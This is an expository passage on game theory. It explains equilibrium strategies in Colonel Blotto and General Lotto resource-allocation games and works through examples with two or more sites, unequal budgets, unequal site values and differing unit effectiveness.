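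If the maxima do add up to V, the pair itself proves that an equilibrium exists. This avoids a difficulty with divisible force, where Bichler and Ghosh point out that the conditions of the usual existence theorems, including the one Boix-Adserà and colleagues use, can fail in Blotto games. They instead prove directly that the most Blue can guarantee itself equals the least Red can hold Blue to.

The check must include every reply the opponent could make. Against (6, 2, 2, 2), Red can win only two sites with whole units, because each site holding 2 units takes 3 to win. If force is divisible, Red can send 2.5 units to each of those three sites and win them all. A finer grid of amounts does not always solve the problem. Bichler and Ghosh construct a two-site game, with ties split, that has an exact equilibrium on arbitrarily fine grids. One player can still gain 1/12 of the total value by deviating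 from that equilibrium to amounts off the grid. This can happen because a strategy on a grid puts positive probability on particular amounts, so an opponent who sends slightly more turns ties into wins.

### Two sites, 12 units against 8

Now suppose Blue, with 12 units, and Red, with 8, contest only two equal sites. Blue tosses a coin to choose between (8, 4) and (4, 8), and Red tosses another to choose between (8, 0) and (0, 8). On average, Blue wins 1.5 sites and Red wins 0.5.

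To check Blue's guarantee, suppose Red sends y units to site 1 and 8 − y to site 2. Red can never beat 8 units, so it can win only the site where Blue has 4. If Blue draws (8, 4), Red wins site 2 when y is below 4. If Blue draws (4, 8), Red wins site 1 when y is above 4. No y meets both conditions, so Red wins a site at most half the time, and it wins nothing if it sends (4, 4).

Red's guarantee holds because Blue can expect to win at most 1.5 sites. Blue always wins the site Red leaves empty, but it wins the other only if it has at least 8 units there. Having 8 at both sites would take 16 units, more than Blue has, so Blue can win the attacked site at most half the time. The two maxima, 1.5 for Blue and 0.5 for Red, add up to the two sites at stake.

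Blue's best fixed allocations, such as (6, 6), guarantee only one site, so the coin toss gains Blue half a site on average. Red gains as much from tossing a coin, because it wins nothing if Blue can predict Red's allocation. Both strategies use whole units, so they also solve the whole-unit version of this game. Dziubiński credits Liang and colleagues (2023) with the study of two-site games in whole units.

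### Why the value moves in steps

Let d = X − Y be Blue's advantage in total force. If both players use everything they have, Blue sending x to site 1 and Red sending y, then Blue wins site 1 when x ≥ y. It wins site 2 when X − x ≥ Y − y, which is the same as x ≤ y + d. Blue therefore wins both sites when

y ≤ x ≤ y + d,

and exactly one otherwise. Red's choice of y creates a window of length d, and Blue wins the second site if x falls inside it.

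When Blue has 12 units and Red has 8, the window is 4 units long. Red's two allocations create the windows from 0 to 4 and from 8 to 12, and no single x lies in both. Blue's two amounts for site 1 are 4 and 8, and every window Red can create contains at least one of them.

The same reasoning works for other budgets. Let m be Y/d rounded up to a whole number. Red can choose m windows that do not overlap and pick one at random, so Blue hits it with probability at most 1/m. Every possible window contains at least one of the amounts d, 2d, …, md, so Blue can pick one of these at random and hit Red's window with probability at least 1/m. Blue therefore expects to win 1 + 1/m sites. This value changes in steps because it depends only on how many windows Red can fit in.

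The table shows these steps when Blue has 12 units. The strategies in each row use equal probabilities and are for the largest budget in that row, but Blue's also work for the row's other budgets.

| Red's budget | m | Sites Blue expects | Blue's amounts at site 1 | Red's amounts at site 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Any |
| Above 6, up to 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 4, 8 | 0, 8 |
| Above 8, up to 9 | 3 | 1.33 | 3, 6, 9 | 0, 4.5, 9 |
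| Above 9, up to 9.6 | 4 | 1.25 | 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 | 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6 |

Red therefore does no better with 8 units than it would with 6.1, but a ninth unit would gain it a sixth of a site. Blue would gain nothing from extra units until it had 16, enough to cover both sites. Roberson's 2006 result for three or more equal sites does not apply here, because with two sites its condition holds only for equal budgets. Its formula, 1 − Y/(2X), would give Blue a share of 1 − 8/24, or 1.33 of the two sites.

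As the budgets approach each other, the steps become smaller and closer together. Mastronardi (2009) reports in *Strategic Political Resource Allocation* that the two American parties allocated $748 million and $713 million across 435 districts in the 2008 congressional elections. If parties with those budgets contested only two equal seats, m would be 21 and the richer party would win 1.05 seats on average.

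### The Gross and Wagner solution

Gross and Wagner solved the two-site game for all budgets and site values. Let site 1 be worth at least as much as site 2, and let ρ = v_2/v_1. When Blue has the larger budget, the value it wins minus the value it loses is, on average,

v_1(1 + ρ^m)/(1 + ρ + … + ρ^{m−1}).

Blue's expected winnings are half the sum of this expression and v_1 + v_2. With two sites worth 1 each, the expression is 2/m, so Blue's expected winnings are 1 + 1/m, as before.

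Blue uses m amounts at site 1, spaced d apart, and each is ρ times as likely as the next larger one. If Red raises its force at site 1 just past one of Blue's amounts, it starts winning site 1 when Blue draws that amount but stops winning site 2 when Blue draws the next larger one. Red gains v_1 times the probability of the smaller amount and loses v_2 times the probability of the larger. Blue's probabilities make the gain and loss equal at every such point, so Red cannot profit from moving force between the sites.

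Red chooses among m amounts for site 1, evenly spaced from 0 to Y, and each is ρ times as likely as the next smaller one. The more valuable site is therefore less likely to get Red's largest force. If sites 1 and 2 are worth 2 and 1 and the budgets are 12 and 8, Blue plays (8, 4) two times in three and (4, 8) one time in three. Red sends everything to site 1 one time in three and to site 2 otherwise. Attacking site 1 wins a value of 2 with probability 1/3, and attacking site 2 wins a value of 1 with probability 2/3, so either attack has an expected value of 2/3. Blue expects the remaining 2⅓.

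Gross and Wagner count a tied site as zero, which changes m when X is an exact multiple of d. Their m is X/d rounded down. At 12 against 8, m is 3 instead of 2, and Blue expects 1.33 sites instead of 1.5. Red can now use three windows, from 0 to 4, from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 12, which touch only at their ends, where Blue gets a tie instead of a second win. With even slightly more than 12 units, Blue expects 1.5 sites again.

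In the equilibrium above, ties occur half the time, whenever both players send 8 units to the same site. Mastronardi gives ties to the stronger side, as in the running example, but says that they never occur in equilibrium.

### All the equilibria

Gross and Wagner found some of the optimal strategies for each player. In *Waging simple wars*, Macdonell and Mastronardi (2015) found the rest for two sites. Mastronardi's dissertation contains an earlier version, in which he states and proves the conditions for an equilibrium strategy when the sites are equal. Each player's possible allocations fall into m separate regions, and an equilibrium strategy must choose each region with probability 1/m. A second condition limits how the player spreads probability within the regions, so that the opponent cannot profit from an allocation that falls between its own regions.

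At 12 against 8, each of Blue's regions shrinks to a single point, so the coin toss between (8, 4) and (4, 8) is Blue's only equilibrium strategy. Red has many, all of which send more than 4 units to site 1 half the time and more than 4 to site 2 the other half. For example, Red can toss a coin between (7, 1) and (1, 7), or send site 1 an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 8 and send the rest to site 2. A coin toss between (6, 2) and (2, 6) also does this, but it isn't an equilibrium strategy because Blue can win both sites every time with (6, 6).

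With 13 units, Blue has some freedom too, since it can still use (8, 4) and (4, 8) and leave one unit unused. It cannot leave two unused, because against (8, 3) and (3, 8) Red could send (4, 4) and win a site every time. *Colonel Blotto game with varied troop count*, a web article based on the 2015 paper, gives a rule for this range of budgets. Blue tosses a coin to choose a site, sends as many units there as Red has in total, and sends at least half that number to the other site.

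The article also describes the paper's graphical method, in which the horizontal axis shows force at site 1, the vertical axis shows force at site 2, and a line marks each player's full budget. When Blue has a budget of 12 and Red has 8, a staircase starts at (8, 0) on Red's line and goes up to Blue's line at (8, 4), left to Red's at (4, 4), up to Blue's at (4, 8), and left to Red's at (0, 8). The staircase touches Blue's line at Blue's two equilibrium allocations. Each step is as wide as the difference between the budgets, so closer budgets mean more steps.

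The full list of equilibrium strategies is useful in practice because the strategies are interchangeable. A player can choose the one that is easiest to carry out, or one that fits a restriction the original game did not have. The list also shows which allocations never appear in an equilibrium strategy. For example, when Blue has 12 units and Red has 8, these include (6, 6) for Blue and (4, 4) for Red.

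### A cap on the force at one site

Suppose Red still has 8 units but can send at most c to either site. If c is above 6, the value to Blue stays at 1.5 sites. Red tosses a coin between (c, 8 − c) and (8 − c, c), or between (8, 0) and (0, 8) if c is 8 or more. To win both sites however the coin lands, Blue would need more than 6 units at each, but it has only 12. Red therefore wins a site at least half the time. Blue's strategy for the uncapped game still guarantees 1.5 sites, since the cap only removes some of Red's options.

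At c = 6, Blue needs a total force of exactly 12 for full coverage, so it sends (6, 6) and wins both sites every time. In whole units, a cap of 7 doesn't reduce Red's expected winnings, but a cap of 6 reduces them to zero.

A similar cap on Blue, of 7 units per site, has a different effect, lowering Blue's expected result from 1.5 sites to 1. Blue's only equilibrium strategy requires 8 units at one site, so the cap rules it out. Red can then win either site for certain by sending all 8 of its units there, but Blue can still guarantee one site with (6, 6).

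## Solving games with three or more equal sites

With two sites, the amount a player sends to one determines how much is left for the other. With three or more, the player can divide the remainder in many ways, so the reasoning about windows no longer solves the game. Expected payoffs depend only on the marginal distributions, meaning the distribution of amounts at each site, so the first step is to find the right ones. The second is to find a coupling, a joint rule for all the sites that produces these distributions and never exceeds the budget.

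### The General Lotto game

The General Lotto game isolates the first step because players must keep to their budgets only on average. Blue could send 20 units in one draw and 4 in the next.

In equilibrium, Blue's amount at each site is uniform on [0, 2X/n], meaning that every amount in this range is equally likely. Red sends nothing to a site with probability 1 − Y/X and otherwise draws an amount uniformly from the same range. In the running example, the range is 0 to 6 and Red leaves each site empty a third of the time. On average, Blue sends 3 units to each site and Red sends 2, for totals of 12 and 8 across the four sites.

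Bichler and Ghosh give a short proof that neither side can do better. Against Blue's distribution, y units win a site with probability y/6, up to a maximum of 1, so each of Red's units wins at most a sixth of a site on average, and all 8 win at most 1⅓ sites. Against Red's distribution, x units, up to 6, win Blue a site with probability 1/3 + x/9. The 1/3 is the chance that Red is absent, and x/9 is the chance that Red is present with no more than x units. Over four sites, Blue's 12 units therefore win at most 4/3 + 12/9 = 2⅔ sites on average. The two maxima add up to four, so the strategies pass the equilibrium test. For other budgets, the same steps give Red nY/(2X) sites, a share of Y/(2X).

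The distributions are uniform because each player's budget has to hold only on average. A player can therefore move force freely between sites and between draws, which makes an extra unit of force equally valuable everywhere. A player will mix over a range of amounts only if each extra unit in that range adds the same chance of winning, and this requires the opponent's distribution to be flat there. Both players also have the same top amount, because sending more than the opponent's maximum is a waste. Blue's average of X/n per site puts this top amount at 2X/n. Red doesn't have enough force to draw from the whole range at every site, so it leaves some sites empty.

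Red could also bring its average down to 2 units by drawing from 0 to 4 at every site, but Blue could then send 3 units everywhere and win each site three times in four, for an average of three sites instead of 2⅔.

The marginal value of force links the game to the all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay their bids, win or lose. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) shows that the players behave as if they were bidding in a separate auction at each site. Winning a site is worth 2X/n units of force to Red and 2X²/(nY) to Blue. In the example these values are 6 and 9, so one more unit of force would win Red a sixth of a site on average and Blue a ninth.

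Economists first used the Lotto game to study elections. In a 1993 model by Roger Myerson, candidates with equal budgets promise money to a very large number of voters, and each voter supports the candidate who offers them more. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* credits Myerson with making the game a standard model of redistributive politics, and Sahuguet and Persico (2006) with finding the payoffs for unequal budgets. Sergiu Hart's 2008 paper on the game also covers the case where forces come in whole units.

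### Fitting the distributions to a fixed budget

In a Blotto game, Blue cannot draw four amounts independently between 0 and 6, because the total would exceed 12 units half the time. The amounts must depend on each other. They must also add up to exactly 12 on every draw, because a total that averages 12 and never exceeds 12 can never fall below it.

Blue can easily do this by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 6 and sending u to one site and 6 − u to another. Blue then repeats this with a new draw for the other two sites. Each amount is uniform on [0, 6], and each pair of sites uses exactly 6 units. If the draws are 1 and 4.5, for example, Blue sends (1, 5, 4.5, 1.5).

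Red gains nothing by learning which sites Blue has paired. If Red sends just over 3 units to both sites of a pair, it wins exactly one of them, because one of Blue's two amounts is always at most 3. Red has then used about 6 units to win one site, the same number as before.

With an odd number of sites, one group must contain three. Suppose a player has 9 units for three sites, so that each amount should again be uniform on [0, 6]. One of Bichler and Ghosh's constructions leads to a simple rule. The player draws t uniformly between 0 and 1 and sends

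6t, 3 − 3t and 6 − 3t

to the three sites in random order. These add up to 9. The first amount covers the whole range evenly, while the second covers the lower half and the third covers the upper half. Pairs and groups of three are enough to build Blue's coupling for any number of sites.

Red's coupling is harder because it must also leave sites empty. Each site should be empty a third of the time, so Red should contest 2⅔ sites on average. It can do this by contesting two sites a third of the time and three sites the rest of the time:

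- With probability 1/3, Red draws x uniformly between 2 and 6 and sends x and 8 − x to two random sites.
- With probability 2/3, Red draws t uniformly between 0 and 1 and sends 6t, 2 − 2t and 6 − 4t to three random sites, in random order.

Both rules use exactly 8 units. A given site is empty with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3. It receives a nonzero amount from the first rule with probability 1/6, and each of the three amounts in the second rule with the same probability. Amounts below 2 come from 6t and 2 − 2t, with a combined density of 1/36 + 1/12 = 1/9 per unit. Amounts above 2 come from 6t, 6 − 4t and the first rule, with a combined density of 1/36 + 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/9. Red's amount at the site is therefore uniform on [0, 6] whenever it is not zero.

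Suppose Blue replies with (3, 3, 3, 3). When Red contests two sites, Blue wins the two that Red leaves empty and an average of half a site from the other two, for a total of 2.5. When Red contests three, Blue wins an average of 2.75. Blue's overall average is 2⅔ sites. Blue gets the same overall average from (6, 6, 0, 0), and from any other allocation that uses all 12 units and sends no more than 6 to a site.

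For larger games, Bichler and Ghosh give a general method. The player first chooses at random which sites to contest, adjusting two probabilities at a time until at most one site remains undecided. The player then merges the contested sites into at most three groups, draws a single amount for each group and divides it among the group's sites. This leaves at most four amounts, for which Bichler and Ghosh give explicit couplings. In the example, Red leaves one site empty, contests two and contests the fourth with probability 2/3.

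This method works only if Red's total force Y is at least 2X/n, the largest amount in its distribution, which means Y/X ≥ 2/n. *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* (2022) uses the theory of joint mixability, which studies when random amounts with given distributions can always add up to the same total. As Bichler and Ghosh report, the paper shows that for equal sites the couplings exist exactly when Y/X ≥ 2/n.

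### Roberson's solution

In his 2006 paper, Brian Roberson described each mixed strategy by its marginal distributions and a copula, a function that combines them into a joint distribution. A player in the Lotto game can use any copula, including the one for independent draws, but a player in the Blotto game can use only copulas whose draws all stay within the budget.

Separating the two parts let Roberson treat each site as an all-pay auction, a contest that economists had already solved. He then had to show that players could produce the resulting distributions without exceeding their budgets. Kovenock and Roberson call this step a major part of the proof.

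By Roberson's theorem, when Y/X is above 2/n, two strategies form an equilibrium if and only if they respect the budgets and have the Lotto distributions at every site. Each player can choose among many couplings. For example, Blue could use the same u for both pairs and still win 2⅔ sites on average, although the number it wins might vary more or less from play to play. But every equilibrium strategy for Blue must use the whole range from 0 to 6, which would be impossible if Blue could send only whole units.

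Kovenock and Roberson call Red's behaviour "guerrilla warfare" because Red abandons some sites at random so that it can fight harder at the others. Blue sends forces to every site but varies the amounts. In the lottery version of the game, both sides contest every site.

The auction values also show what happens when unused force is worth something. Kovenock and Roberson report results by Dmitriy Kvasov for equal budgets, and by Roberson and Kvasov for unequal ones. If winning a site is worth v units of unspent force, and the budgets are not too unequal, the players act as if Red had a budget of

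min{Y, nv/2}

and Blue had a budget of

min{X, nv/2, √(nvY/2)}.

In the example, both sides spend everything if a site is worth at least 9 units, which is Blue's value in the auction. If a site is worth 6.25 units, Blue spends only 10 of its 12, while Red still spends all 8. Blue then expects to win 2.4 sites instead of 2⅔, but the 2 units it saves are worth more than the 0.27 of a site it gives up.

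### When Red has less than 2/n of Blue's budget

Below this ratio, the Lotto distributions require Red to send more to a site than it has in total. The Blotto game still has an equilibrium, but Red's expected number of sites is lower than in the Lotto game. The table gives this number for each range of Y/X, with an example for each range that uses four sites and gives Blue 12 units.

| Y/X | Red's expected sites | Red's budget in the example | Blotto value | Lotto value |
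|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/n to 1 | nY/(2X) | 8 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/(n − 1) to 2/n | 2 − 2X/(nY) | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 1/n to 1/(n − 1) | 2(m − 1)/(nm) | 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 1/n or less | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the third row, m is Y/(X − (n − 1)Y) rounded up to a whole number. Dividing a number of sites by n gives the share.

**Red has 5 units.** Red picks two sites at random and splits its 5 units between them at a random point. If Blue sends x units to a site, where x is at most 5, it wins that site with probability 1/2 + x/10. With 12 units, Blue therefore wins at most 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 sites on average, which guarantees Red an average of at least 0.8.

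Blue can hold Red to an average of 0.8 sites using whole numbers of units. Blue picks j at random from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and sends j and 6 − j units to one pair of sites, then does the same for the other pair. To beat the k smallest of these five amounts at a site, Red must send more than k units there. With 5 units in total, Red can beat at most four amounts across all the sites, and each amount has probability 1/5.

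Red would do worse by sending everything to a single site chosen at random, because Blue could send 5 units to each of two sites and Red would win only half the time.

Roberson's solution has the same distribution for Red but a different one for Blue. Blue sends exactly 5 units to a given site with probability 1/5, and otherwise sends an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 5. Blue can do this within its 12 units by drawing s and t independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then assigning one of two sets of amounts to the four sites in random order. The amounts are 5, 5t, 2 − 2t and 5 − 3t with probability 4/5, and 5s, 5 − 5s, 2 + 3t and 5 − 3t with probability 1/5.

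Blue therefore has at least two equilibrium distributions here. Roberson's 2006 paper treated Blue's distribution in this range as unique because its proof assumed that Blue never favours a particular amount. *Errata* (Roberson 2010) corrected this, since Blue can favour a particular amount once Y/X is 2/n or less. Red's distribution and the payoffs are still unique.

The errata also moved the case where Y/X is exactly 2/n into the range below it. With 12 units against 6, both payoff formulas give Red one site, but Blue no longer has to randomise, because it can send 3 units to each site and Red would need more than 6 units to win two. At the other end of the range, with 12 units against 4, Blue can send 4, 4, 2 and 2 units in random order, which holds Red to half a site on average.

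**Red has 3.5 units.** Blue can now cover three sites completely and have 1.5 units left for the fourth. If it always did this, Red could send 1.75 units to each of two random sites and win the weak one half the time. Blue does better by sending 3.5 units to each of two random sites and treating the other two as a two-site game. It divides its remaining 5 units between those two as (3.5, 1.5), (2.5, 2.5) or (1.5, 3.5), with equal probability.

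Red's best strategy is to send all 3.5 units to one random site with probability 2/3, and 1.75 units to each of two random sites with probability 1/3. If Blue covers three sites, Red wins a quarter of the time when it concentrates and half the time when it splits, for an average of 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. If Blue sends (3.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5), Red wins half the time when it concentrates and never when it splits, which also averages 1/3.

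The general formula is derived the same way. Blue covers n − 2 random sites and has X − (n − 2)Y units left for the other two. In that two-site game, Blue's advantage is X − (n − 1)Y, and Red would win (m − 1)/m of a site on average if it knew which two sites were open. Because Red doesn't know, any site it attacks is open with probability only 2/n, so it wins 2(m − 1)/(nm) sites on average.

The value therefore changes in steps, as it does with two sites. When Blue has 12 units, Red expects to win nothing with 3 units, a quarter of a site with more than 3 and up to about 3.43, and a third of a site with budgets from about 3.43 to 3.6. The steps become smaller as Red's budget approaches 4 units, where Red expects to win half a site.

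**Red has 3 units.** Blue sends (3, 3, 3, 3) and wins everything, since it passes the test for full coverage.

The tie rule matters throughout the range below 2/n. In *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, Kovenock and Roberson (2008) give ties to the player with more force, so that this player doesn't have to send amounts just above the weaker player's whole budget. When Red has 5 units, for example, Blue can stop Red by sending exactly 5 to a site only because Blue wins ties. If the players split ties instead, Red could send all 5 units to one site and expect 0.9 of a site against either of Blue's strategies above. Blue could still get arbitrarily close to 3.2 sites by planning as if Red had slightly more than 5 units. Above 2/n, the value is the same under either tie rule.

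### Where the Lotto game misleads

Paarporn and Marden note that the Lotto game has closed-form solutions for arbitrary budgets and site values, while the Blotto game has them only in special cases. For equal sites, the Lotto value equals the Blotto value when Y/X is at least 2/n. Below that ratio, it overstates Red's strength.

The games differ below a ratio of 2/n because of the number of sites Red contests. In the Lotto game Red contests nY/X sites on average, so a weaker Red contests fewer sites, and at a ratio of 2/n it contests two. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* explains that a Red with a fixed budget cannot keep reducing the number of sites in this way below 2/n. A Lotto player with 3 units can leave each site empty three times in four and still send up to 6 units, twice its budget, to any site it contests.

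For this reason, no finite budget guarantees that Blue wins every site in the Lotto game unless Red also faces a cap. To limit a Red with 3 units to a tenth of a site on average, Blue needs 60 units according to the Lotto formula. In the Blotto game, 12 units are enough to stop Red from winning any site.

The Lotto strategy can also be a bad choice. If Blue has 12 units and draws the amount for each of four sites uniformly between 0 and 6, Red can win half a site on average with only 3 units. Blue would win all four sites for certain by sending 3 units to each. Modellers should therefore check the ratio of the budgets before using the Lotto solution. A budget that holds only on average may be realistic if a player can save force in one round and use it in another, but not in a single contest with a fixed stock of force.

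By the formulas in the table, the Lotto game overstates Red's winnings by at most half a site, and the error is largest when Y/X is exactly 1/n. As a share of all sites, the error is at most 1/(2n), which shrinks towards zero as the number of sites grows.

For any fixed ratio of budgets, the values also become identical once there are enough sites. The next table shows this when Blue has four times as much force as Red.

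| Number of sites | Red's expected sites in the Blotto game | Red's expected sites in the Lotto game |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

With more than eight sites the values remain the same, because Y/X is then above 2/n.

More sites also make it easier to turn Lotto distributions into playable allocations. If Blue draws each amount independently between 0 and 6, its total has a standard deviation of about 29% of the budget with four sites and about 6% with a hundred. With a hundred sites, scaling the amounts to meet the budget therefore changes each only a little. *Approximate Equilibria in Non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto and Lottery Blotto Games* constructs strategies that are simple to compute even in large games. It shows that their approximation error becomes negligible with enough sites, even if the players disagree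 about what the sites are worth.

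## Handling sites of unequal value and forces of unequal effectiveness

When sites differ in value, each player scales the amount it sends to each site in proportion to that site's value. The solution is otherwise the same as for equal sites, as long as no site is too valuable.

Let v_i be the value of site i and V the total value of all sites. In the General Lotto game, Blue's amount at site i is uniform on

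[0, 2v_iX/V].

Red sends nothing there with probability 1 − Y/X and otherwise draws from the same range. With n sites of equal value, v_i/V is 1/n and the range is [0, 2X/n], as before.

Suppose four sites are worth 4, 3, 3 and 2, and Blue has 12 units against Red's 8.

| Site | Value | Range | Blue's average | Red's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 2 |
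| 3 | 3 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 1.33 |

Each of Red's units wins an average value of 1/2, wherever Red sends it. For example, a unit adds a 1/8 chance of winning 4 at site 1, or a 1/4 chance of winning 2 at site 4. Red's 8 units therefore win at most 4. If Blue sends x units to site i, up to the top of the range, it wins v_i/3 + x/3 on average, so its 12 units win at most 4 + 4 = 8 across all sites. The two maxima add to the total value of 12, which confirms the equilibrium. Red's share is Y/(2X), or one third, the same as with equal sites.

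### Fitting the amounts to the budgets

Blue's coupling is easy here because sites 1 and 4 together are worth as much as sites 2 and 3 together. Blue draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and sends (8u, 6 − 6u, 6 − 6u, 4u), which always adds up to 12.

Red must also leave each site empty a third of the time. The following rule does this and always uses exactly 8 units:

- With probability 1/3, Red draws s uniformly between 0 and 4 and sends 8 − s to site 1 and s to site 4.
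- With probability 2/3, Red draws t uniformly between 0 and 1 and tosses a coin to send 4t to either site 1 or site 4. A second coin toss decides whether sites 2 and 3 get 6 − 6t and 2 + 2t, or 2 − 2t and 6 − 2t, in random order.

Site 1, for example, gets nothing a third of the time, between 4 and 8 units a third of the time, and between 0 and 4 units the rest. If Blue replies with (4, 3, 3, 2), it wins an average value of 7 when Red uses the first part of the rule and 8.5 when Red uses the second, or 8 overall.

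### When one site is too valuable

Red cannot send more than its whole budget to a site, so the top of every range must be at most Y. This means that no site may hold more than

Y/(2X)

of the total value. In the example the limit is 8/24, or one third, and site 1 is exactly at the limit with 4/12. *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* proves that the couplings exist whenever the sites meet this condition, and only then. The proof uses a general result about amounts that are either zero or uniform between zero and some maximum. Such amounts can always add up to the same total exactly when none of the maxima exceeds that total.

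Now suppose site 1 holds half the total value, so that the sites are worth 6, 2, 2 and 2. The range for site 1 becomes 0 to 12, and Red would have to send more than 8 units there in two draws out of nine. Red could send 8 units in those cases and otherwise keep the same distributions. Blue could then reply with (8, 4, 0, 0), which always wins site 1 and gives Blue an average value of 9⅓ instead of 8.

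Blue should change its strategy too. Its Lotto distribution sends more than 8 units to site 1 a third of the time, even though 8 are always enough to hold it. By using the surplus better, Blue can keep Red's expected winnings below the Lotto value of 4. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* shows that the Lotto distributions cannot form a Blotto equilibrium if they require either player to send more than its budget to a site.

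### Which cases have a solution

*Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* describes a geometric solution for games with equal budgets in which no site holds more than half the total value. The method appears in papers by Oliver Gross (1950) and Jean-François Laslier (2002). The player sorts the sites into three groups and draws a triangle whose side lengths equal the groups' total values. The player then picks a random point inside the triangle's inscribed circle and sends each site an amount proportional to its value times the point's distance from its group's side. These amounts add up to the same total wherever the point falls, because each distance times the length of its side is twice the area of the triangle formed by that side and the point, and the three such triangles fill the large one. If the player picks the point by projecting a random point on a sphere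 onto the circle, each site's amount is uniformly distributed.

Caroline Thomas's method, published in 2018, also assumes equal budgets but gives each site its own side of a polygon. The polygon must have a circle inside it that touches every side. With four sites, this means the two pairs of opposite sides must have the same total length, as they do for site values of 4, 3, 2 and 3 in that order.

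Both methods also work for Blue when Blue is stronger, since Blue's distributions don't depend on Red's budget. They don't give Red a strategy, because a weaker Red must leave some sites empty.

For unequal budgets, Schwartz and colleagues solved the game when more than 2X/Y sites share each value. With 12 units against 8, that requires at least four sites of each value, so their theorem does not cover the example above. Their method gives each group of equally valuable sites a fixed part of the budget, in proportion to the group's total value, and randomises only within groups. If four sites are worth 2 each and four are worth 1 each, Blue sends 8 units to the first group and 4 to the second, while Red sends 5⅓ and 2⅔. Kovenock and Roberson had already circulated a more general version, which also covers players who value the sites differently.

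*An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* removes the need for groups, but it does not solve games in which some site exceeds the limit of Y/(2X). Those games have been solved only in special cases, such as two sites or equal sites.

### When the players value sites differently

A site may matter more to one player than to the other. The payoffs then no longer add up to a constant, and both players can gain by concentrating on different sites.

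The all-pay auction still describes each site. Let λ_B be the value to Blue of one more unit of force, and λ_R its value to Red. If Blue values site i at b_i and Red values it at a_i, winning the site is worth b_i/λ_B units of force to Blue and a_i/λ_R to Red. Neither player sends more than the smaller of these two numbers. The player with the larger number always contests the site, and the other stays away with probability 1 − (smaller/larger). λ_B and λ_R must take values at which each player uses exactly its budget on average.

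Suppose Blue has 12 units and values four sites at 4, 4, 2 and 2, while Red has 8 units and values them at 2, 2, 4 and 4. The solution is λ_B = 2/9 and λ_R = 1/2.

| | Sites 1 and 2 | Sites 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to Blue, in units of force | 18 | 9 |
| Worth to Red, in units of force | 4 | 8 |
| Range | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 |
| Blue's average at each site | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that Red stays away | 7/9 | 1/9 |

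Blue sends most of its force to the sites it values less, because Red fights harder for them. Blue expects to win sites worth 9⅓ by its own values, and Red expects to win sites worth 4 by its own. If they agreed on values with the same total, Blue would expect only 8 and Red would still expect 4. These distributions also work with fixed budgets, since no range extends beyond Red's 8 units.

Blue's strategy depends on being right about what Red wants. If Red actually wants sites 1 and 2, it can send 4 units to each and win both, which leaves Blue with a value of 4. Blue can protect itself by ignoring Red's values and using the ranges based on its own values, which are 0 to 8 at sites 1 and 2 and 0 to 4 at sites 3 and 4. This guarantees Blue an average of 8 whatever Red wants.

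In an example from *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, both players have the same budget and agree on the value of sites that hold a tenth of the total value. Half of the remaining sites are worth nine times as much to one player as to the other, and the reverse holds for the other half. The Lotto version of this game has five equilibria with different payoffs. In one of them, each player wins 82% of the total value, as that player values the sites. In the most lopsided ones, one player wins 93% and the other 54%. Each player therefore needs to know which equilibrium the other has in mind, unlike in the constant-sum game.

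*An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* shows that the equation for the ratio of λ_B to λ_R has between one and 3n + 3 solutions, and gives a fast way to find them all. The approximate solutions for games with many sites also allow for such disagreements, but the analysis in *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019) mostly assumes that site values stay within fixed bounds as the number of sites grows.

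### How effectiveness and head starts change the required force

In the model by Vu and Loiseau, one of Red's units is worth q_i of Blue's at site i, and Blue has a head start of p_i units already in place, or Red has one if p_i is negative. The force Blue needs to be sure of the site becomes

r_i = max{0, q_i min(Y, c_i) − p_i}.

The next table applies this to a Red with 8 units and no caps.

| Situation at the site | q_i | p_i | Required force |
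|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Red's units are half as effective | 1/2 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue has 2 units in place | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Red has 2 units in place | 1 | −2 | 10 |

If the game consisted of these four sites, Blue would need 28 units for full coverage. A head start of 8 units at a site where q_i is 1 would hold that site without any allocated units. Both players could then ignore it and play on the other sites.

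### Unequal effectiveness

A uniform effectiveness q changes only Red's budget, from Y to qY, but this can move the game outside the range where the simple formula works. In the example with values 4, 3, 3 and 2, if Red's units are half as effective, Red has the equivalent of 4 units. The limit on a site's share of the total value then falls from a third to a sixth, and three of the four sites exceed it.

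When effectiveness varies by site, the players' strategies change as well. Suppose four sites are equally valuable, and Red's units are fully effective at sites 1 and 2 but half as effective at sites 3 and 4. Blue should then draw u and w independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and send

(8u, 8 − 8u, 4w, 4 − 4w).

Each unit Red sends to a site now adds 1/8 to Red's chance of winning it, whichever site Red chooses, so Red wins at most one site on average.

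Red can guarantee this average by choosing two sites and splitting its 8 units between them at a random point. It chooses the pair {1, 2} with probability 1/3, and each of the pairs {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} with probability 1/6. Red therefore contests sites 1 and 2 twice as often as sites 3 and 4, where its units are less effective.

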